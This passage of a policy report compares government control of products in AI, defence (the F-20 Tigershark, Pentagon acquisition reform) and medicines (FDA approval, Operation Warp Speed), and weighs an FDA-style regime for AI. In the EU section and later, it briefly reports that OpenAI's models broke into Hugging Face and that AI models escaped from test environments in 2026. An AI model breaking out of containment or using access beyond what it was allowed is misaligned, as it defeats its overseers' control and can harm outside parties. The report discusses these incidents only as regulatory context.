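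Anthropic didn't join the lawsuit. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* reports that the company, when asked about the suit, referred to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic needed Commerce to lift the order, and a hostile court case might have delayed that.

OpenAI had even less reason to go to court. It had filed confidentially to go public on June 8, according to the Miami Herald, and a public fight with the government would have worried investors. It was waiting only for a general release, which it expected within weeks. The White House had also made a request rather than a formal decision, and under the Administrative Procedure Act courts can usually review only final decisions.

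Winning a lawsuit might not bring the company much money either. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people can't sue federal officials for damages for retaliating against their speech unless Congress allows it. A judge could order officials to stop, but by then the company might have released the model and started negotiating over the next one. During the lawsuit, the company would still need export licences, contracts and approval of early users from the same officials.

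Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation, which threatened billions of dollars in revenue and had no end date. Companies therefore seem most likely to challenge severe, lasting penalties. A company may never challenge a two-week delay in court, even if the delay is unlawful, so the lack of court rulings against this kind of pressure is weak evidence that it is legal.

### Written powers in Europe and China

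The European Union's AI Act includes several of the powers that American officials have had to improvise. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

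Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the model, restrict its sale in the EU or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

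Companies don't need the Commission's approval before a launch. If the Commission objects later, the company can argue from a published law, has a right to respond before any fine, and can ask a court to cancel or reduce the fine. Anthropic had much less protection when it received the Commerce letter.

The European process is also much slower. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has reported similar accidents. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission had not publicly announced a formal investigation by that date.

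The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the accidents. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it isn't clear that a model escaping from a closed test counts as that. If the lawyers are right, Europe's powers start too late to cover some of the most dangerous stages of a model's development.

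China requires companies to get permission before they launch some AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The company files with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and can't lawfully launch until officials accept the registration.

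The tests mostly concern content. Under official standards, a company should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The 5% limit discourages companies from blocking every mention of politics. Unacceptable material includes calls to overthrow the socialist system, but also discrimination, false advertising and violations of privacy.

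These rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally or for research, or services that it doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a powerful model without registering it.

### Do any of these laws reach the choice of what to build?

They reach it in a few limited ways.

| Law | Effect on what a company builds |
|---|---|
| US export controls | Can limit which foreign staff work on a model, and which chips foreign developers can buy |
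| Defense Production Act | Can pay for new production; its power to order a different model is untested |
| EU AI Act | Bans some products, such as social scoring systems, and gives officials early notice of very large models |
| Chinese registration rules | Restrict the training data and answers of models offered to the public |

In Europe, a company has to tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. It may know this before the model is finished, when it sets aside the chips to train it. But the Commission can't tell the company to build a smaller model or to work on medicine instead of coding.

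China's rules affect training more directly. Under the standards, a developer should sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. That changes what a model learns, but the developer still chooses the model's size and purpose, and when to start work on the next model.

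## How far does government control of product decisions go in defence?

In defence, officials regularly decide in advance what a company will build. They have the most control over work the government pays for, but they also have some control over weapons that companies develop with their own money.

### From a requirement to a weapon

A new American weapon has traditionally started with a requirement, a formal statement of what the armed forces need. For an aircraft, it might specify the range, the payload and the type of radio. The Pentagon then asks companies for designs, pays one or more of them to develop the weapon, and decides at set points whether to continue. For the largest programmes, the main decisions come before full development and before production, when an official called the milestone decision authority has to approve the plan for developing and buying the weapon. Congress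 also has to approve the funding, usually every year.

This is direction in the sense used earlier, though it normally starts with a contract that the company was free to turn down. Officials can also end a project by stopping its funding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, dropped two weapons from its latest detailed reviews because they had been cancelled: the M-10 Booker, an Army combat vehicle, and a hypersonic missile.

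The Pentagon's process for acquiring weapons is very slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes and puts the average time to deliver a first usable capability at more than 12 years. The Pentagon expects to spend over $2.4 trillion on its most expensive weapons. GAO lists overly prescriptive requirements among the causes of delay, since a company may spend years trying to meet a specification officials wrote before anyone knew what was practical.

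### What the 2025 reforms changed

On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). Under this system, the joint staff looked for gaps in the military's capabilities and approved requirements to fill them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025). Hegseth and Feinberg also told a council of senior generals and admirals to stop reviewing most requirements that come from a single service, such as the Navy. Officials are now supposed to rank the military's biggest problems, tie money to them, and involve companies earlier through experiments, according to Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025).

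The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, which followed in November, goes further. It calls for a move from "requirements-based acquisition to solutions-based acquisition," in which officials describe a problem and companies propose and demonstrate ways to solve it. Suppose the Army required a drone that flies 600 kilometres, and a company had one that flies 500 kilometres and sells for a tenth of the expected price. Under a strict requirement, the company couldn't bid. If officials instead asked for a way to find missile launchers hidden in a forest, they could test the cheaper drone and buy it.

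The strategy also makes commercial products the default and replaces some lengthy studies of alternatives with demonstrations. It gives authority over groups of related programmes to new portfolio acquisition executives, who are supposed to be able to move money between projects and adjust a weapon's features quickly. GovWin IQ's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes* (2025) describes plans to delegate programme decisions to the services and these executives. The U.S. Air Force announced in July 2026 that it had given its own executives the new role.

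Companies should gain more say over design under this system, but officials still choose the problem, the budget and the winning company. A government executive who can change a weapon's features without asking a council might even have more day-to-day control over a project than before.

It is too early to tell how much will change in practice. GAO found that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with similar aims. One created a faster route for projects that should take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with technologies that weren't ready.

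### Why companies build what the Pentagon wants

A company that disagrees with the government's requirements for a tank has no other customer at home, and it needs the government's permission to sell its preferred design abroad. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) describes the defence buyer as "monopsonistic", meaning that a single customer dominates the market. Such a customer can set the specification because a product that doesn't meet it may have no other use.

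The government also takes on much of the financial risk. When it funds development, the contractor doesn't have to recover the full cost from later sales and can plan around a large order that may last for decades. In return, the contractor lets officials make decisions that a company selling to the public would normally make itself.

But the Pentagon also depends on its suppliers. Prime contractors deal directly with the government and manage whole weapons programmes. According to the strategy, mergers have reduced their number from 51 to five since the end of the Cold War. Officials unhappy with one of the five have few others to turn to, and they rely on the contractors' engineers to tell them what is possible. The government can insist on a weapon with certain features and still get it late or over budget.

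The strategy also aims to influence what companies do with private money. Officials plan to tell investors which problems matter most, how large the market for a solution could be and what returns to expect. They may also guarantee purchases in advance. A start-up that knows the Navy will buy 1,000 underwater drones has a good reason to develop them, even without a government instruction or grant.

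### Controls on work that companies fund themselves

Defence contractors can charge some of their own research to the government as a general business cost, which raises the prices of their contracts. A contractor that spends $100 million on projects it has chosen itself, and gets 70% of its business from government contracts priced by cost, could recover about $70 million. For large contractors, Pentagon purchasing rules have long limited this recovery to research of potential interest to the military.

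That test is broad enough to cover work that might make weapons cheaper or lead to technology with both civilian and military uses. A company can still pursue a project that fails the test, but it has to pay the full cost itself, which makes the project much more expensive for the company than one that passes.

Export licences give officials more power, because officials can refuse to allow a sale. American companies need the State Department's permission to export weapons or technical information about them. They may even need it to brief a foreign air force on an aircraft. A company can spend years developing a product for a foreign customer and then learn that it can't make the sale.

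The government can also restrict an invention through a secrecy order. If the head of an interested agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must withhold publication and the patent, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). This can happen even when a private inventor owns the invention and paid for all the work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The mildest orders mainly prohibit export and let the owner disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes. The strictest ban all disclosure and require secure storage.

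The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, including 356 new ones. The patent office reported 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, of which only 76 applied to private inventors, with none in 2024. For the 2025 fiscal year, a speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gave figures of 6,543 orders in effect and 18 on private inventors.

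A secrecy order controls who can learn about an invention, but not what the inventor develops next. A small company may still have to abandon a product, or hope that the government buys it, if the order stops it from publishing the idea, patenting it or showing it to investors.

### The fighter that nobody bought

Northrop's F-20 Tigershark shows how these controls can determine whether a privately funded product succeeds. Northrop, a California aircraft maker, also made the F-5, a fairly simple fighter that Washington allowed friendly countries to buy. By the mid-1980s it had sold more than 2,600 F-5s to 32 countries. The company began planning a successor in the 1970s. It estimated that the world would need about 4,000 light fighters to replace older aircraft, and it hoped to sell up to 1,500 of them, according to *A Case Study of the F-20 Tigershark* (Martin and Schmidt, 1987).

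Government policy affected the project from the beginning. In May 1977 President Jimmy Carter banned companies from developing aircraft solely for export, to restrain the arms trade. The next year the Air Force approached Northrop about a new version of the F-5 for Taiwan, which wanted about 160 aircraft. Carter vetoed the sale in October 1978 without an official explanation.

In January 1980 President Carter relaxed the ban on developing fighters for export. Companies could now develop one if the government didn't pay for it and its capability fell between those of the F-5E and the F-16, a more advanced fighter made by General Dynamics. The government had therefore set limits on Northrop's design before giving the company any money or orders.

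Within those limits Northrop had a lot of freedom, because it had no long military specification to follow. Its chief executive, Tom Jones, sent his staff a one-page memo asking for an aircraft with 80% of the F-16's capability at half the cost. The first aircraft left the factory in August 1982, a month ahead of schedule and 32 months after the company approved the project.

By then Northrop had lost its protected market. In July 1981 the Reagan administration had begun allowing exports of the best American fighters case by case. Pakistan, Venezuela and South Korea soon got permission to buy F-16s, and other countries wanted them too. In January 1982 the administration also refused to let Taiwan buy a more advanced fighter than the F-5E, which ruled out one of the most likely buyers of Northrop's new aircraft.

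Northrop tried to turn its intermediate fighter into a rival to the F-16 by adding a better radar, more engine thrust and more fuel. These changes improved performance but made the aircraft more complicated, which weakened the original case for a cheap fighter that was easy to maintain. Northrop got permission to brief 42 countries on the fighter. Some potential buyers, including Jordan, wanted the US Air Force or another large customer to order it first.

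Northrop therefore needed an American sale to win foreign ones. In a 1984 Navy competition for 14 aircraft, General Dynamics offered the F-16 at about the same price as Northrop's fighter and won. In April 1985 Northrop offered the Air Force 396 fighters at $15 million each, when the F-16C cost about $18 million. General Dynamics responded by offering a simpler F-16 at $13.5 million. Congress took an interest, and the Congressional Budget Office (1985) studied whether lawmakers should make the Air Force buy more than one type of cheaper fighter to keep suppliers competing.

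Congress ordered a competition for 270 air defence fighters. On October 31, 1986, the Air Force decided to modify 270 F-16s it already owned. Northrop closed its F-20 fighter programme at the end of that year, after spending about $1.2 billion and selling no aircraft.

The US government helped define the F-20, but it also blocked sales to Taiwan, let a stronger competitor into the market and declined to buy the aircraft itself. Nobody ordered Northrop to stop building the F-20, but these decisions left the company without buyers.

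Martin and Schmidt judged changes in export policy to be the main cause of the F-20's failure. They also blamed Northrop, which based its reliability claims on about 1,500 test flights with carefully maintained aircraft and failed to convince Air Force officials. Two of the three completed aircraft crashed, killing their pilots, and although investigators found no fault in the aircraft, the accidents hurt sales. Many foreign governments also preferred the more prestigious F-16 once they could buy it. Without the export restrictions, the F-20 might still have failed, or Northrop might have designed a different aircraft.

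The Air Force had its own reasons to favour the F-16. It recovered $745,000 of its development spending for each one sold abroad, and more foreign users would make spare parts easier to find in an emergency. Northrop executives alleged that officials hadn't given the F-20 equal time when they briefed foreign buyers. The Air Force and State Department replied that Northrop had too little test data. We can't tell how many sales Northrop lost to any bias, but the Air Force was judging the F-20 as a possible customer while benefiting from F-16 exports.

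Northrop survived because it had other government work, including the B-2 bomber. Its dependence on that work probably gave it a reason to avoid a public fight with the Pentagon over the F-20. After the F-20, some subcontractors were reluctant to pay for their own research on Northrop's next fighter project.

### Do officials choose well?

The F-20 is a single case with several possible explanations. Howell and colleagues had much better evidence on the related question of whether the military gets better results when it specifies a product or when companies propose one.

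One study examined the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives small companies money to develop new technology. In conventional competitions, officials asked for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From May 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need.

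Government evaluators scored the proposals in both kinds of competition, and the available budget determined how many could win. The researchers compared companies just above the winning score with those just below it. These companies should be much alike, so the award is the most likely reason for any difference in how they did later. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won an award from the programme before, and the researchers followed them until January 2023.

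| Later result | Winning an open award | Winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | 12 points more likely | No positive effect |
| Patent | 8.9 points more likely | No positive effect |
| More awards from the programme | No effect | More likely |

These effects are large, given that only about one in six companies in the sample won a later military contract of this kind and that the open awards were worth about $50,000, a third as much as the conventional ones. The conventional awards seem mainly to have helped companies win more of the same awards, a poor result for a programme meant to produce technology that the military will use.

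The open competitions attracted younger companies, more of them from places like Silicon Valley, so they might have worked better only because they drew better applicants. But Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* reports that a large difference remained among 507 companies that had applied to both kinds of competition. Conventional competitions with less specific topics also produced more patents than those with very narrow ones.

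One likely explanation is that officials can't ask for a technology they don't know about. A company that makes software for warehouses may see a use for it on an air base before anyone in the Air Force does. Anduril, a start-up that builds military software and hardware, got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. But a company this successful is weak evidence of how the average winner does.

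The study has some limits. A later contract didn't have to be for the technology that won the award, and venture capital and patents measure commercial promise better than military value. Rathje works for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research, which gave them access to confidential scores but also connected them to the organisation they were evaluating. The results also come from small, early projects. The researchers suggest that openness works best for technology with many civilian uses and parts that are easy to swap. Nuclear submarines have neither, and a navy can't rely on start-ups to propose them.

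In the open competitions, officials did not specify what they wanted, but they still decided which companies got the money. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Pentagon with such a programme to hold at least one open competition a year.

### How much of this applies to AI?

AI developers have a large private market at home, which Northrop lacked. Banks, hospitals and programmers buy the same models that the military uses, and most of the leading companies' revenue comes from private customers. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, for example, was worth far less than its other business. A military order can pay for a special version of a model, but it is too small a part of the business to determine what other customers get.

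The Pentagon also usually joins a weapons project before development starts, whereas it typically buys an AI model that a company has already designed for others. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. If officials took two years to agree on a requirement, they would be describing a model several generations out of date. They could still commission something narrower, such as a model that identifies submarines from sonar recordings, and would then have much the same control as they have over a missile.

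The rules on self-funded research would also affect AI companies less. Investors and private customers pay for most of their work, so they have little need to recover the cost through military contracts. Secrecy orders apply to patent applications, and a company can keep a model's weights and training methods as trade secrets without filing one. The orders could still cover a chip design or training technique that a company wanted to patent.

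Of the government's powers over defence products, export control carries over best to AI. Officials could decide which countries received the F-20, and in June 2026 they used export law to cut off foreign users of Fable 5. Northrop's experience also shows the risk of designing a product around an export limit, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip for China. If an AI developer spent a year building a weaker model for foreign customers and Washington then allowed exports of the strongest one, few customers would want the weaker version.

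An export ban should do less damage to an AI company if the company can identify its American customers and keep serving them. Anthropic couldn't identify its American customers in June. A fighter maker deals with a few dozen governments and knows who they are, so officials can block one sale without disturbing the others. The same kind of control can easily affect people whom officials never meant to stop when a model has hundreds of millions of users.

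## How far does government control of product decisions go in medicines?

A drug company usually develops its products for patients and insurers rather than for the government, and no official tells it which diseases to work on. But it can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that the drug is safe and works. The FDA's main power is therefore a veto in the sense used earlier. The company knows this from the start, so the veto affects its decisions years before it applies for approval.

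*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts how Congress created this power after a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a drug but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required evidence that drugs work.

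### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

| Step | What the company decides | What the FDA decides | Reasons and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human trial | Which drug to develop, and for which disease | Whether to block the trial | Written reasons; appeal within the agency |
| Later trials | The design, with or without the FDA's advice | What evidence it expects to see | Written advice; disputes go to senior officials |
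| Application | When to apply, and for which use | Approval or refusal | A letter listing the problems; the company can try again, appeal or ask for a hearing |
| Sale | The price, the launch date and whether to sell at all | The label, warnings and any limits on prescribing | The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs; the company can dispute the terms |

Before giving an experimental drug to people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 C.F.R. Subpart C*), the company can begin the trial 30 days later without a letter of approval, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines a hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running.

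FDA staff have to try to settle the problem with the company before ordering a clinical hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. A partial hold may let doctors keep treating the patients already in a trial while stopping new ones from joining, according to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024). The FDA gives its full reasons within 30 days of ordering a hold. It has promised to reply within 30 days of receiving the company's answers to all of them, according to FDA guidance.

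A hold takes effect at once, even if the company appeals. When the FDA was writing these rules, someone suggested delaying holds unrelated to patients' safety or rights until the company had used up its appeals. The FDA answered that its reviewers had little time to decide, and that a company could later change a trial substantially without warning. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also took effect immediately, but the government gave no detailed reasons and no timetable for its reply.

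Companies usually test a drug in three phases, starting with a small trial to find a tolerable dose and finishing with one or more large trials to confirm that the drug works. Before the large trials, they normally meet FDA staff to discuss how many patients to enrol, what to compare the drug with and which results to measure. The company can ignore this advice, but the people giving it work for the agency that will later decide whether to approve the drug. The company can also ask for a written agreement on the design, which the FDA can abandon only in limited circumstances, such as the discovery of an important new scientific problem.

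If the FDA refuses an application, it sends a letter describing what is wrong, and the company often runs another trial and applies again. The agency kept most of these letters private until it began publishing them in 2025. By November 2026 it seemed to have paused publication (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

Approval covers particular uses, though doctors can generally prescribe the drug for other uses. For a few drugs with serious risks, the FDA also limits who can prescribe or receive them. Isotretinoin, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, is available only through a programme that registers doctors, pharmacies and patients. The programme resembles the selection of trusted partners for an AI model, but its conditions are public and any doctor who meets them can join.

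### How often does the FDA overrule its advisers?

For some decisions the FDA consults an advisory committee of outside experts, which discusses the evidence in public and usually votes. The vote isn't binding. Several studies have counted how often the agency departed from it.

| Period | What the count covers | FDA departed from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2015 | 376 votes | 22% |
| 2010–2021 | 409 meetings, including those without a vote | 12% |
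| 2020–2024 | Committee votes | 16% |
| 2025 | 7 meetings | 43% |

The 2008–2015 figure comes from a study of committee votes reported by BioWorld, and the next comes from Daval and colleagues' *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023). The last two come from the investment bank Jefferies, as reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The studies counted different kinds of decisions, so the differences between the first three figures may not mean much. The jump in 2025 represents only three decisions.

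In the 2008–2015 study, the FDA was generally more cautious than its committees, according to RAPS, an association for people who work in drug regulation. But in two of the three cases where the FDA disagreed with its committees in 2025, it approved drugs they had voted against.

The FDA now consults its expert advisory committees about new drugs much less often. Committees considered 59% of newly approved drugs in 2011 but only 6% in 2021 (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). When officials overrule a committee, the public can compare their explanation with the experts' arguments, but without a meeting, outsiders may not learn that experts would have disagreed.

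### The cancer drugs that companies don't develop

A company chooses projects partly by estimating how long it will take to satisfy the FDA. A patent lasts 20 years from filing. Suppose a company files two years before human trials start, and the FDA takes a year to review the results. If the trials take 3 years, the company has 14 years left to sell the drug without competition from copies. If they take 12 years, it has 5, not counting any extension the law allows.

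A trial may show within a year or two whether a drug helps patients with advanced cancer live longer. A similar trial in early-stage cancer might take a decade, because most patients survive for many years. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, used these differences in survival to study which projects attract investment. They found that private research focused disproportionately on late-stage cancer rather than early treatment and prevention.

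They estimated that, as a result, American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life. The figure depends on assumptions about how many useful drugs the missing research would have produced, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The FDA can reduce the problem by accepting a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In some blood cancers, for example, doctors can measure whether cancerous cells have disappeared instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Budish and his co-authors found that the tilt towards short projects was much weaker where the agency accepted such measures. If the surrogate is a bad one, however, a drug can improve the test result without helping anyone live longer.

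The FDA's standard of evidence, together with the patent system and investors' impatience, made some projects unattractive, including in cancer prevention, although no FDA official told a company to neglect that field. The agency's choice of what to measure therefore influences which drugs companies develop, even though it can't order them to develop any. Investors also respond to how clearly the FDA explains its standards. When it announced a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs in October 2026, an analyst said investors might face less of a "guessing game" (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

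### Can a faster review change what companies develop?

Congress has tried to influence drug research by offering companies faster reviews. A company that wins approval for a drug against certain tropical diseases, rare childhood diseases or threats such as anthrax can receive a priority review voucher. It can use the voucher to have another drug reviewed in six months instead of ten, or sell it to another company. One voucher sold for $350 million.

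All seven companies that GAO interviewed for *Priority Review Vouchers* (2020) said vouchers were a factor in their decisions, though only one called them pivotal. But those companies benefited from the programme and had a reason to praise it. GAO also found three studies of vouchers' effects, and only one detected any change in drug development.

*Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development* (Hwang and colleagues, 2019) compared drugs for rare childhood diseases with drugs for rare adult diseases, which don't qualify for vouchers. After the voucher programme began, more childhood drugs moved from the first phase of trials to the second, but the rate at which new childhood drugs started or completed testing did not change. Vouchers may therefore have sped up existing projects without creating many new ones.

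The tropical disease programme had even less visible effect, since the number of drugs entering trials didn't rise. In the study of drugs and vaccines against threats such as anthrax, 25 of the 26 products in trials already had public support, so vouchers could add little. These studies covered only a few years, and drug development is slow, so effects may still appear later.

Vouchers also move other companies' drugs ahead in the FDA's queue. GAO found that 12 of the first 16 vouchers used had been sold to a different company. According to RAPS, FDA officials complained in 2016 that the voucher programme for childhood diseases interfered with their own public health priorities, and said they had seen no evidence that it worked.

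A newer programme tied faster drug reviews to the president's priorities. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers and promised their holders a decision in one to two months. A drug could qualify by serving any of five national priorities, including affordability and making medicines in the United States. The agency awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Critics worried that the programme favoured companies that had met Trump's demands, such as lowering prices.

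The drugs still had to meet the usual approval standards, but a company that cut its prices to get a faster decision would have accepted a condition unrelated to its drug's safety. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers," according to RAPS's *DIA*. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, although the health department said it was continuing.

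### Do deadlines make reviews worse?

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of FDA reviews, and in return the FDA has promised to meet deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients got some useful drugs much sooner, but reviewers short of time may have missed dangers.

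Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They first reported that 14% of the near-deadline group later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter admitted that they had left out four or five severe warnings. He said the agency's records also had errors.

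KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. The gap was still large, but it came from roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Drugs with confusing evidence may also take longer to review and be riskier to begin with, in which case the deadline wouldn't be the cause.

Later research makes that explanation less likely to be complete. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) looked at informal deadlines, such as the end of a month or the weeks before a national holiday. Approvals rose before these dates in several countries, and the drugs approved then had more reported harms. A difficult application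 is no more likely to be ready just before Christmas than at other times, so this pattern points more strongly to rushed work.

The 2008 study argued that hiring more reviewers would keep reviews fast without adding to the risk. The same argument would apply to government testers of AI, who have to work within a company's launch schedule.

### Operation Warp Speed

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government funded vaccine development, bought doses and decided whether anyone could use them. Operation Warp Speed, which Trump announced in May 2020, supported six leading vaccines based on three technologies, so that one failure wouldn't ruin the effort. Moderna received about $955 million for development and a $1.5 billion order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money but had a $1.95 billion order that depended on its vaccine succeeding.

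The orders let companies start making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. A company spending its own money would normally wait, because it might have to throw the doses away. So officials changed which vaccines companies could afford to pursue, and how quickly, without designing the vaccines.

The government also influenced how Moderna ran its main trial. The trial began on July 27 and needed 30,000 volunteers, but it was recruiting too few Black and Hispanic people, who were dying of COVID-19 at higher rates. Federal officials pressed for a more representative group. On September 4, chief executive Stéphane Bancel told CNBC that Moderna had slowed enrolment to achieve this.

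Moderna finished enrolling volunteers on October 22, with 37% from minority groups. The slowdown may have helped Pfizer finish first. Moderna had its own reasons to agree to the request, since doctors and patients would trust the results more, and the FDA had already encouraged companies to recruit from the worst-affected groups. But the government making the request was also paying for the trial, helping to run it and buying the product, so Moderna would have found it hard to refuse.

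That autumn the White House and the FDA disagreed over how soon companies could seek emergency authorisation for their vaccines. The FDA wanted them first to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the final dose. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within that time. The rule made authorisation before the presidential election on November 3 almost impossible.

The White House held up the FDA's guidance, and Trump said he might not approve it. On October 6 the FDA put the two-month standard in documents for a public meeting of its vaccine advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, and Trump called the rule a "political hit job" on Twitter.

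The standard affected the companies' schedules. Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine worked but waited to apply until November 20, once it had enough safety data. The FDA's advisers supported authorisation by 17 votes to 4 on December 10. The next day, according to press reports, Trump's chief of staff told FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn to authorise the vaccine by evening or resign. Hahn disputed that account. The FDA authorised the vaccine that night, when the evidence and its advisers already supported doing so.

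Trump wanted a COVID-19 vaccine quickly and had authority over the FDA, but he didn't get one before the 2020 election. The agency's scientists had a standard they could defend in public, and the companies didn't want to sell a vaccine that people distrusted. In September, nine companies had promised not to seek authorisation until large trials showed that their vaccines were safe and worked. Published rules and public advisers made it harder for the president to rush a decision unnoticed, although they didn't make the FDA independent of him.

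### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

In May 2026 White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration might require companies to prove future AI models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug," according to Fortune (2026). Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) concluded that Executive Order 14409 "slams the door" on an FDA for AI, but the idea still has support outside the government. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style system in October, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026).

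The most detailed plan is Salvador's, which borrows more from the approval of aircraft than of drugs. It would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A company would need permission before training and would have to estimate what the model could do. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and experiments to test them. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting out how the company could release it.

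This plan would give a regulator much more control over an AI company's product plans than the FDA has over a drug company's. A drug company can make a new molecule without asking the FDA, which normally gets involved when the company wants to test it on people. Salvador wants earlier control because a company could use a dangerous model internally, or thieves could steal it, before any launch. The escapes of models from test environments in 2026 support his concern. But a regulator that has to authorise training might block a project because of a mistaken forecast.

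Salvador acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or reliable experiments to test each one. A drug company names a disease and a group of patients, then measures whether the patients get better. A general model might both write software and answer medical questions, so a regulator would have to decide which of its uses to test.

The statistics of drug trials would also be hard to apply to AI. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 1 in 1,000. But suppose 300 million people use an AI model and one in 10 million wants to build a weapon with its help. That would be 30 people, and a trial with 3,000 ordinary users would almost certainly include none of them. AI testers therefore look for the worst thing a model can do, but if they don't find it, they still don't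 know how likely someone else is to find it.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, raise related problems. Carpenter, who also led the study of review deadlines, has spent much of his career studying the FDA. He and Ezell argue that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier models badly, because:

- it is hard to say where the regulated product begins and ends;
- experts may not be able to estimate the probability of some harms at all;
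- harm can spread to people who never used the product;
- different companies may train, adapt and sell the same model.

Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, shows how hard it is to define the product being approved. If approval covered only the model, the regulator might ignore the safeguards that made Fable 5 safer to sell. If approval covered the whole system, Anthropic might have needed new approval for the classifier it added after the recall, which would have delayed a security fix.

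Product changes after approval are probably an easier problem to solve than the lack of an agreed test. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve plans for future changes to medical devices, so a company can update an AI system within agreed limits without applying again. An AI regulator could likewise approve plans for stricter filters in advance, but require a new review if the company trained the model to be much better at hacking.

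A regulator also does not have to understand everything inside a model. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out that researchers can show that a drug works without knowing its full mechanism. It says the main difficulty is that an AI system, unlike a drug with its stable chemical composition, changes and has effects that depend on where people use it.

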